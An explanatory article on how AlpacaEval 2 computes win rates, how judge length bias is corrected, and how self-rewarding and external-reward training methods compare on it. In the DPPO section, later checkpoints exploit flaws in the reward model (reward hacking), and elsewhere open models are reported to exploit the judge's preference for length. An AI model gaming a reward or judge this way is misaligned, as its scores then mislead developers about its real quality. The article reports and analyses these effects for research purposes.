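# How external reward models and LLM judges affect AlpacaEval 2 scores and comparisons between training methods

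## What does AlpacaEval 2 measure, and where do stronger models enter?

AlpacaEval 2 is an automatic benchmark for chat models. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions, and a strong language model, the judge, compares the two answers to each instruction. The score, called the win rate, is the tested model's average share of the judge's preference. Researchers at Stanford University released the first version of AlpacaEval in 2023 and the second in January 2024. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run costs less than ten dollars and takes under three minutes, and papers on new ways to train chat models have used the benchmark widely.

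Many of those training methods also rely on a model that grades answers. In external-reward methods, the grader is a separate reward model whose score predicts whether people, or a stronger AI, would prefer an answer. In self-improving methods, the model under training grades its own answers. External-reward methods usually score higher on AlpacaEval 2, but a higher score can come from better answers or from the training and test graders happening to reward the same features. To tell these apart, one has to know exactly what the test computes and where a stronger model can influence the result.

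### From 805 instructions to a win rate

The instructions come from five existing collections (self-instruct, open-assistant, vicuna, koala and hh-rlhf). Most are short. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, an evaluation toolkit's page on the benchmark, lists an average length of 165 characters and a maximum of 1,917. Each is a single request without a follow-up, such as "How did US states get their names?". AlpacaEval's makers acknowledge on its leaderboard page that the instructions are mainly simple, and they suspect that this makes the best commercial models look closer to open ones than they are.

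For an instruction $x$, the tested model $m$ writes one answer, $z_m$. The baseline $b$ is GPT-4 Turbo, in the version that OpenAI named gpt-4-1106-preview, and its answer $z_b$ is already on file. The judge is GPT-4 Turbo as well. It receives the instruction and both answers, in random order and under neutral names, and outputs a single token that names the better one. The software then looks behind that token, at the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two names, and so obtains a number $f$ between 0 and 1: the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. A clear win might contribute 0.95 and a narrow one 0.55. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the win rate as the average of these numbers over all instructions, in percent:

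$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

The baseline scores 50 against itself, and if the two models trade places a score of 30 becomes 70.

The case for using a language model to judge answers goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Agreement is lower on AlpacaEval's own human data. The GPT-4 judge in the first version of AlpacaEval matched the majority of human annotators in 69.2% of comparisons, while a single annotator matched the others in 65.7%. A rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2%.

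Zheng and colleagues also documented ways in which such judges go wrong. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, which is why AlpacaEval randomises the order. They also took answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of it, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Fluent answers that were simply longer turned out to be a larger problem than this crude padding.

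### Length control

Dubois and colleagues showed the problem with the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. When they added a line to its prompt asking for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%. A developer could therefore change the score by about 40 points without changing the model.

Their remedy starts from a counterfactual: how often would the judge prefer the tested model if its answers were exactly as long as the baseline's? To estimate this they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

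$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\cdot\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the tested model's answer wins, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the two models. The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference, then applies tanh, so that each further increase in the difference has less effect. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight of length for this pair of models. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for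 the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ sets how much the tested model's chance of winning depends on that difficulty.

If the two answers have equal length, the difference is zero, $\tanh(0)=0$, and the length term drops out. What remains is the length-controlled (LC) win rate:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose that for one instruction, the model and instruction terms add up to −0.5, and the tested model's longer answer adds 0.6 through the length term. The regression then predicts a win with probability $\sigma(0.1)$, about 52%. Without the length term, the probability is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 38%. The LC win rate averages the probabilities computed without the length term.

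The difficulties $\gamma_x$ come from one joint regression over all models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. A weak penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ makes the score harder to game. Without it, someone could cut every answer to a few characters except those that are already good and about as long as the baseline's, and the regression would attribute all the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7. The LC win rate was 25.9 without the penalty and 12.2 with it, which is still more than three times the raw win rate.

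The length correction works very well for the baseline model, where the range between the concise and the verbose prompt shrank from 22.9–64.3 to 41.9–51.6. It works less well for other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4 to 23.2 on the raw score and from 21.6 to 33.8 on the controlled one, a spread of 13.8 points before and 12.2 after. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the spread grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread relative to the level of the scores fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining spread may be legitimate, since a terse answer can leave out something useful, but it would be a mistake to treat an LC win rate as free of length effects.

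The second check was agreement with people, measured against Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Length control raised AlpacaEval 2's Spearman correlation with the Arena, a measure of how closely the two rankings match, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison used 38 models, and the bootstrap p-value for the difference is 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 for the LC win rate among 20 top models. The 0.98 and 0.92 figures both come from pools of quite different systems from different developers. A comparison of training methods usually involves two versions of the same small model, and a benchmark that ranks a whole leaderboard correctly can still get such a pair wrong.

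Length control also changed the leaderboard rankings. Commercial models with short answers rose, and the June 2023 GPT-4 climbed twenty places. Three open models whose names include PairRM, an external reward model, fell eight places each. All three gave longer answers than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues interpret such losses as a sign that open models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, and at least some of these three models' earlier advantage evidently came from length.

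The standard score corrects only for length, although the regression could include terms for other biases, such as list or heading use. Some published figures lack even the length correction. For example, EvalScope's version of the benchmark reports only the raw win rate.

### How a preference pair trains a model

The training methods at issue begin with a seed model, usually one that already follows instructions, and improve it with preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). The usual recipe has three steps:

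1. Sample $K$ answers to the prompt from the model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Let a labeller rank them.
3. Keep the best as $y_w$ and the worst as $y_l$, and throw the rest away.

For example, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at a temperature of 0.8 (the setting that controls randomness). It then scored the answers with PairRM and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

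The labeller, which does the ranking in the second step, can be a group of people, a reward model, a large language model with a grading prompt, or the model being trained. The same model can serve as both labeller and judge, but the labeller's verdicts go into the training data, while the judge's go into the score.

A reward model learns from comparisons that someone has already labelled. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes the odds. If two answers to the same prompt have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

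$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(r_1-r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If a reward model scores one answer a point above another, the higher-scoring answer should win 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, it should win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelled comparisons as probable as possible. The trained reward model can then rank new answers without new labels, but its rankings still reflect the preferences of the people or the AI that labelled its training set. A model that trains only on its own answers therefore receives outside information through the reward model's rankings.

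For the training step proper, most of the methods use direct preference optimization (DPO) or a relative of it. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trained a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reinforcement learning. They start from the same goal: to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the trained model and a reference model, so that the model does not drift too far. That problem has an exact solution,

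$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,/\,Z(x),$$

in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$ and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over all possible answers. But one can solve the equation for the reward. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for answer $y$, the trained model's divided by the reference model's. Then $r(x,y)=\beta\,h(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward constant is the same in both and cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only probabilities which the two models can compute directly:

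$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which training minimizes, and $\theta$ is the set of weights being trained. $h_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm $h(y)$ for the model with those weights, measured against the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the seed model. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model.

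At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

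The labeller affects the DPO loss only by deciding which answer gets the subscript $w$ and which gets $l$. The loss contains no term for truth, usefulness or style, and if a different labeller swaps the two subscripts, the same procedure pushes the model in the opposite direction. Papers often describe DPO as training without a reward model, which is correct for the loss, but a reward model may well have assigned the subscripts.

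Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) studied more than ten DPO variants in *RainbowPO* and complained that fair comparisons are scarce because papers differ in seed model, data and experimental setup all at once.

### Four places for a stronger model

A model stronger than the one under training can affect an AlpacaEval 2 result as teacher, labeller, judge or baseline. The easiest way to see the difference is to follow one prompt all the way through. Take "How did US states get their names?" and a small open chat model as the seed. (Developers normally draw training prompts from other collections than the test's; one prompt for both stages just keeps the example short.)

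After the seed model writes five answers, the developer may bring in a teacher, a stronger model whose own answers serve as training examples or references. For instance, GPT-4 might write a sixth answer, and the developer might use it as the preferred answer in the pair. GPT-4's facts, wording and layout then go into the training data.

The labeller then ranks the five answers. Suppose the third is short and correct, and the fifth has bold headings and a dozen examples, one of them wrong. The seed model, grading its own answers, might rank the third first, while an external reward model might rank the fifth first. DPO makes answers like the top-ranked one more likely, so the two rankings would produce different models. A labeller still has less influence than a teacher, because it only ranks answers and cannot add a fact to the training data that none of the five contained.

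After training ends and the weights are fixed, the new model answers each question once, and the software fetches the baseline's stored answer. The model's win rate depends on the baseline. In the first AlpacaEval, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against the older text-davinci-003. In AlpacaEval 2, its win rate on the leaderboard is 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, before length control. GPT-4 had not become worse, but the judge also changed between versions, so the baseline does not account for the whole drop.

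The judge is the last stage. AlpacaEval's documentation includes a verdict on this prompt, with GPT-4 as the tested model. It comes from a variant of the judge that, unlike the standard one, writes out its reasons. The variant preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer and cited its bold headings, extra categories and wider range of examples. The two answers contradict each other, since one traces "Alabama" to Choctaw words for "thicket clearers" and the other to words for "plant gatherers" or "herb gatherers". The judge's explanation does not mention this and describes the losing answer as accurate. A single verdict proves little, but this one is consistent with the makers' observation that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy.

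The teacher and labeller are therefore part of the training method, and replacing either produces a different model that gives different answers. Replacing the judge or the baseline, which are part of the test, changes the model's score but not its answers.

Problems arise when the same model, or a closely related one, is used in both training and evaluation. GPT-4 Turbo is already both the baseline and the judge in AlpacaEval 2. If GPT-4 also serves as teacher or labeller, training pulls the model towards the preferences of its eventual judge. A reward model can have the same effect indirectly if its own labels came from GPT-4. AlpacaEval's developers have long cautioned that the judge may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. They add in the documentation that this has seemed a smaller problem in practice than length bias, though they base that impression on the leaderboard, not on a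 controlled experiment.

### Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the retired judge

Papers on training methods often report two other benchmarks alongside AlpacaEval 2. One is Arena-Hard, built by Li and colleagues. An automatic filter selected its 500 demanding prompts, many of them technical, from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314), once in each order, and rates its preference on a five-point scale.

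MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay, each with a follow-up question. In its usual form, a GPT-4 judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline.

All three tests thus use judges from one family, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard normally use the same judge. A method that gains on both has scored higher with that judge on two different sets of questions.

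OpenAI shut down that judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, on 26 March 2026, together with gpt-4-0314, the Arena-Hard baseline, according to its *Deprecations* page. The baselines' answers survive as stored text, but a judge has to read each new answer, so nobody can now produce a new AlpacaEval 2 score under the original conditions through OpenAI's service. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary entry, dates the official leaderboard's last update to 27 December 2024. It also notes that the software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as judge in August 2025, with scores that are not comparable to the old ones. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

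## How do self-improving and external-reward methods work, and what do they score?

Self-improving methods reached AlpacaEval 2 in January 2024, the month the benchmark was released. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade its own answers and trained it on the grades. They argued that an ordinary reward model stays frozen while the chat model improves, so the reward model's quality limits what the chat model can learn. A model that grades its own answers might become a better grader as its answers improve.

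### Self-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained Meta model without instruction training. They first fine-tuned it on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with human-written, human-ranked answers. They used 3,200 of the answers to teach the model to respond to requests, and 1,630 example gradings to teach it to grade answers. Open Assistant has ranks but no scores or reasons, so they used an earlier fine-tuned version of the model to generate those. They kept a grading only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranks.

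After this preparation, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
2. It grades each answer three times, out of five points, and the average becomes the answer's score.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one $y_l$. If the two scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

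Under the grading prompt, an answer can earn up to five points. It gets one for relevant information, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully addressing the question's basic elements. The fourth point requires a comprehensive, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires an expert answer tailored to the user, with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification before giving the score.

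Before any training in grading, the model ranked pairs of answers as humans did 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% with an older one that offered the five levels as a multiple choice. Training on the worked gradings raised the first figure to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labelled training raised it to 81.7%. The labeller improved along with the model, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped, but most of its skill came from the human rankings.

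On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate was 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round on its own labels and 20.4% after two. These are raw win rates, because length control did not exist yet, and the average answer meanwhile grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed, and its effect could be large, given how far Dubois and colleagues moved raw win rates just by asking models for longer or shorter answers. There is some evidence of a real gain, since Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models when they compared answers blind on 50 instructions. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and they conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

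### Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained for chat. It keeps the Self-Rewarding cycle but adds a rule for choosing training pairs, to counteract the growing length of responses, and also trains the model to grade better.

In each of four rounds, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer eleven times. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 determines which scores count as nearly equal. The preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least

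$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min},$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)\,S_{\min}+\rho\,S_{\max}$. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4. Every answer with 4.4 or more then counts as a top answer. If the 4.8 answer has 2,400 characters and a 4.5 answer has 1,700, the shorter one becomes $y_w$. With $\rho=0$, the rule simply picks the highest and lowest scores.

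To improve its grading, the model takes on a third role, which the paper calls the meta-judge and which is used only in training, not in the benchmark. For each prompt, the procedure selects the answer whose eleven scores vary most. The model then compares pairs of its own gradings of that answer and decides which one applies the five-point scheme more accurately. It sees each pair in both orders, and wins from the position it tends to favour count for less. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the results into a score for each grading, and the highest- and lowest-scoring gradings form a preference pair. DPO then trains the model on these pairs and the pairs of answers.

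Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled (LC) win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. Self-Rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. Longer answers explain little of the gain, since the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters and the final raw win rate is nearly the same as the LC win rate.

It is less clear that the meta-judge explains the four-point lead over Self-Rewarding. After three rounds the methods were almost level, with Meta-Rewarding at 35.5% and Self-Rewarding at 34.9%. Most of the lead appeared in the fourth round, when Meta-Rewarding no longer trained on gradings. The length settings also differed. Self-Rewarding used $\rho=0$ for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, while Meta-Rewarding used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. Raising Self-Rewarding's fourth-round setting to 0.3 lifted its score only to 35.8%, so that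 round's setting is unlikely to explain the lead, but the settings in the earlier rounds still differed.

The third role, the meta-judge, also developed faults. When two gradings gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The model's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds, which made it harder to tell good answers from very good ones. Training on gradings stopped after the second round.

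### The external counterparts

External-reward methods use the same cycle of sampling, ranking and training as self-improving methods, but a separate model ranks the responses. The best-known results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were obtained with one of two reward models.

The smaller one, PairRM, has 0.4 billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of the model it labels for. It comes from *LLM-Blender* (2023), a system that collects answers from several language models, uses PairRM to discard the poor ones, and fuses the rest. PairRM reads two answers together and estimates which is better, rather than scoring each answer alone. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, it was trained on a large amount of human and GPT-4 data.

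Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used PairRM to label answers to about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Their method, SPPO, treats training as a game in which the model tries to write answers that beat its own previous answers. For an answer $y$, PairRM estimates $\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$, the probability that it beats a typical answer from the current model $\pi_t$. Training then minimises

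$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\,\big[\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An answer that should win 80% of its comparisons becomes more probable, one that should win 30% becomes less probable, and one at exactly 50% stays where it is. DPO, by contrast, looks only at the difference between two answers and can lower the probability of both. After three rounds, SPPO had raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an LC win rate of 38.8%.

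SPPO is called "self-play" because the model competes with itself, but it is an external-reward method because PairRM determines which response wins. Wu and colleagues write that it needs no supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger language models. The training run never calls GPT-4, but the labels still carry indirect supervision from it if GPT-4's preferences helped to form PairRM.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a larger reward model built on Llama-3 8B. ArmoRM learned from eight datasets to predict 19 ratings for an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network, trained on ten datasets of preference pairs, then weights these ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can count most for a dangerous request and helpfulness for a mathematics problem.

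Most of the 19 ratings rise with length. To correct for this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of them:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad R=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i'.$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th rating, $g_i(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$, and $R$ is the final score. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and GPT-4 Turbo with a grading prompt scored 84.2. Wang and colleagues suggest ArmoRM as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many labelling jobs.

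SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, has used both reward models. It makes a single pass over the UltraFeedback prompts and replaces the DPO loss with

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

Dividing by the answer lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ gives an average per token, so a long answer gains nothing from its length alone. The margin $\gamma$ requires the preferred answer to score higher by a minimum amount, and SimPO doesn't use a reference model. With PairRM's labels, SimPO brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO on the same pairs. With ArmoRM's labels, SimPO brought the model to 53.7%.

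### Newer methods

Work on self-improvement since 2025 has mostly dealt with weaknesses in the original cycle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that a model's best and worst answers grow more alike from round to round. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap between the two shrank ninefold over four rounds. The DPO gradient shows why this matters:

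$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. If the two answers are nearly the same, the last bracket approaches zero and learning stops.

The remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training. The rejected answer can come from the initial model if that model wrote a worse one, and the preferred answer can come from a temporary, further-trained model if the current model scores it higher. Each round therefore trains two models, so two rounds take about as much training as four ordinary ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached an LC win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for Self-Rewarding. Four rounds without the temporary model still reached 25.7%, so most of the gain came from using the initial model's rejected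 answers.

In the same experiments, the gain from self-labelling depended heavily on the seed model. Self-Rewarding raised the score of a 70B Llama model from 20.0% to 35.6%, but that of a 3B one only from 3.0% to 3.4%, and the temporal version did no better on the small model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this dependence mathematically. After one round on $n$ samples, the error can shrink no faster than roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is larger for a poorer seed model. Over many rounds the seed's influence fades in this analysis, because the early rounds reward answers in which the model is already confident and so make it more consistent. The 3B model seems to have benefited little from this in four rounds.

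*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the five-point scale and has the model compare its own answers directly. The model writes four answers and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward depends on its share of wins. Comparisons count only if the two lengths differ by less than about 20%, and a shorter winner earns more. The model also receives a reward for each comparison that agrees with the overall ranking, so it learns to grade consistently. Reinforcement learning updates the model as it goes, without DPO or preparatory fine-tuning.

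SERL raised the LC win rate of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 Alibaba model, from 52.4% to 59.9%. When Ou and colleagues removed the reward for consistent comparisons, the win rate reached only 54.5%. When they rewarded only the model's grading and not its answers, it scored 51.5%, slightly below the 52.4% it started with.

*ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used no labeller. It gave a model contrasting instructions, for example to be honest or dishonest, and measured how the model's internal activations differed. Steering the activations in one direction during writing produces the preferred answer, and steering them in the other direction produces the rejected one. A Llama-3 8B model with basic chat training scored 23.2% with this method, compared with 16.5% using ArmoRM's ranking and 16.0% using Self-Rewarding in the same study. But ICON² also wrote its own training prompts, which improved results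 under ArmoRM's ranking too, so the steering explains only part of the gain.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with an external 8B reward model from the Skywork series. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate from 59.4% to 77.1%, and the paper's own variant, DPPO, raised it to 80.9%. Much of DPPO's gain depends on length control. Its answers averaged 2,003 characters, down from 3,147 for the original model, and its raw win rate rose by 10.5 points, compared with 21.5 for the LC win rate. The 80.9% comes from an early checkpoint. Later checkpoints earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, which the paper attributes to the model having learned to exploit flaws in the reward model (reward hacking).

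### The scores side by side

The table gives LC win rates in percent, except in the first row, where only raw win rates exist. "Before" is the seed model's score, or the score after initial fine-tuning if the seed had no chat training. The two rows from the Meta-Rewarding paper use the seed model's score, so their gains include the effect of fine-tuning on grading examples before the first round.

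| Seed model | Method | Labeller | Outside data besides the seed | Before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Self-Rewarding | the model itself | human answers and rankings; prompts from Llama 2-Chat 70B | 9.9 → 20.4 (raw) | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Self-Rewarding with length rule | the model itself | human rankings; prompts from Llama-2-70B-Chat | 22.9 → 35.5 | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* |
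| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta-Rewarding | the model itself | human rankings; prompts from Llama-2-70B-Chat | 22.9 → 39.4 | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SPPO | PairRM | PairRM's human and GPT-4 data; UltraFeedback prompts | 22.9 → 38.8 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | PairRM | PairRM's human and GPT-4 data; UltraFeedback prompts | 26.0 → 44.7 | Meng and colleagues |
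| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | ArmoRM | ArmoRM's rating and preference data; UltraFeedback prompts | 26.0 → 53.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Self-Rewarding | the model itself | Open Assistant and UltraFeedback; gradings by GPT-4o | 8.7 → 19.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Temporal Self-Rewarding | the model itself | Open Assistant and UltraFeedback; gradings by GPT-4o | 8.7 → 27.9 | Wang and colleagues |
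| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | Self-Rewarding | the model itself | existing prompts | 5.6 → 16.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | DPO | ArmoRM | ArmoRM's data; existing prompts | 5.6 → 16.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | ICON² | none | hand-written contrasting instructions | 5.6 → 23.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Rewarding, no preparation | the model itself | UltraFeedback prompts | 52.4 → 51.3 | Ou and colleagues |
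| Qwen3-8B | Meta-Rewarding, no preparation | the model itself | UltraFeedback prompts | 52.4 → 54.7 | Ou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | SERL | the model itself | UltraFeedback prompts | 52.4 → 59.9 | Ou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | DPPO | Skywork reward model | the reward model's data; UltraFeedback prompts | 59.4 → 80.9 | *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* |

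Rows with the same seed and the same source are the safest to compare. Comparing rows with different seeds reveals almost nothing about the methods, because the seeds' own scores differ so much. Qwen3-8B scored 52.4% before any of this training, higher than every trained Llama model in the table except the one trained with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels. The judge can differ too. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for the Temporal Self-Rewarding results, as did *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). In the latter study, GPT-4o was also the teacher and one of the opponents, and the paper warns that its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard or with other papers.

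The five rows on Llama-3-8B-Instruct come from three papers and allow only a rough comparison, because the untrained model's score varies by source. The leaderboard lists it at 22.9%, the Meta-Rewarding team measured 24.6%, and Meng and colleagues report 26.0%. *S-SPPO* (2026), which extends SPPO and still uses PairRM, gives results under two evaluation protocols. The untrained model scores 22.9% under the first and 28.3% under the second, and the finished SPPO model scores 38.8% and 44.8%. Scores are about six points higher under the second protocol, but the gain from training is about 16 points under both.

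Gains over the seed are therefore a better, though imperfect, guide than final scores. Meta-Rewarding gained 16.5 points and SPPO gained 15.9. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports that the standard error of a raw win rate on these 805 instructions can reach 1.9 points, so the two are tied. SimPO gained 18.7 points with PairRM and 27.7 with ArmoRM, and only the ArmoRM version is far ahead. In this group, then, using an external labeller was not enough to bring a clear advantage over a model's own labels. The clear advantage came only with ArmoRM, which was used with a different loss and different prompts from Meta-Rewarding's.

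### Outside help in self-improving methods

The Meta-Rewarding paper presents its result as evidence that models can improve without human supervision, and contrasts this with SPPO's reliance on human feedback. But Meta-Rewarding also relies on human feedback, though less, because before the first round the researchers fine-tuned the model on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, which depend on human rankings. This step alone raised the LC win rate from 22.9% to 25.5%. The training prompts came from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model almost nine times as large, and according to the paper's analysis they resemble AlpacaEval's instructions more closely than Arena-Hard's.

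Other self-improving methods also rely on outside models. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the model learned to grade from examples that GPT-4o had graded, and GPT-4o was later the judge. This may have raised the scores of both the temporal version and its Self-Rewarding baseline, but it does not favour the temporval version because both had the same preparation.

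The seed model can be the largest outside input. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had extensive instruction training before any of these experiments, and Meng and colleagues note that its developer has not disclosed the procedure. A model that grades its own answers relies on the preferences it learned in such training. SERL uses no human rankings or stronger labeller and takes only prompts from UltraFeedback, but it also starts from a model already trained for chat.

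To compare methods without outside signals, Ou and colleagues removed the fine-tuning on human answers and gradings from Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding. Self-Rewarding then lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about a point, and Meta-Rewarding raised it by 2.4 points, compared with the 16.5 points it had gained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The missing fine-tuning may explain these weaker results, but Qwen3-8B was also a far stronger starting model, and the study didn't test it with the fine-tuning included.

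## How much does the score change when only the source of the training labels changes?

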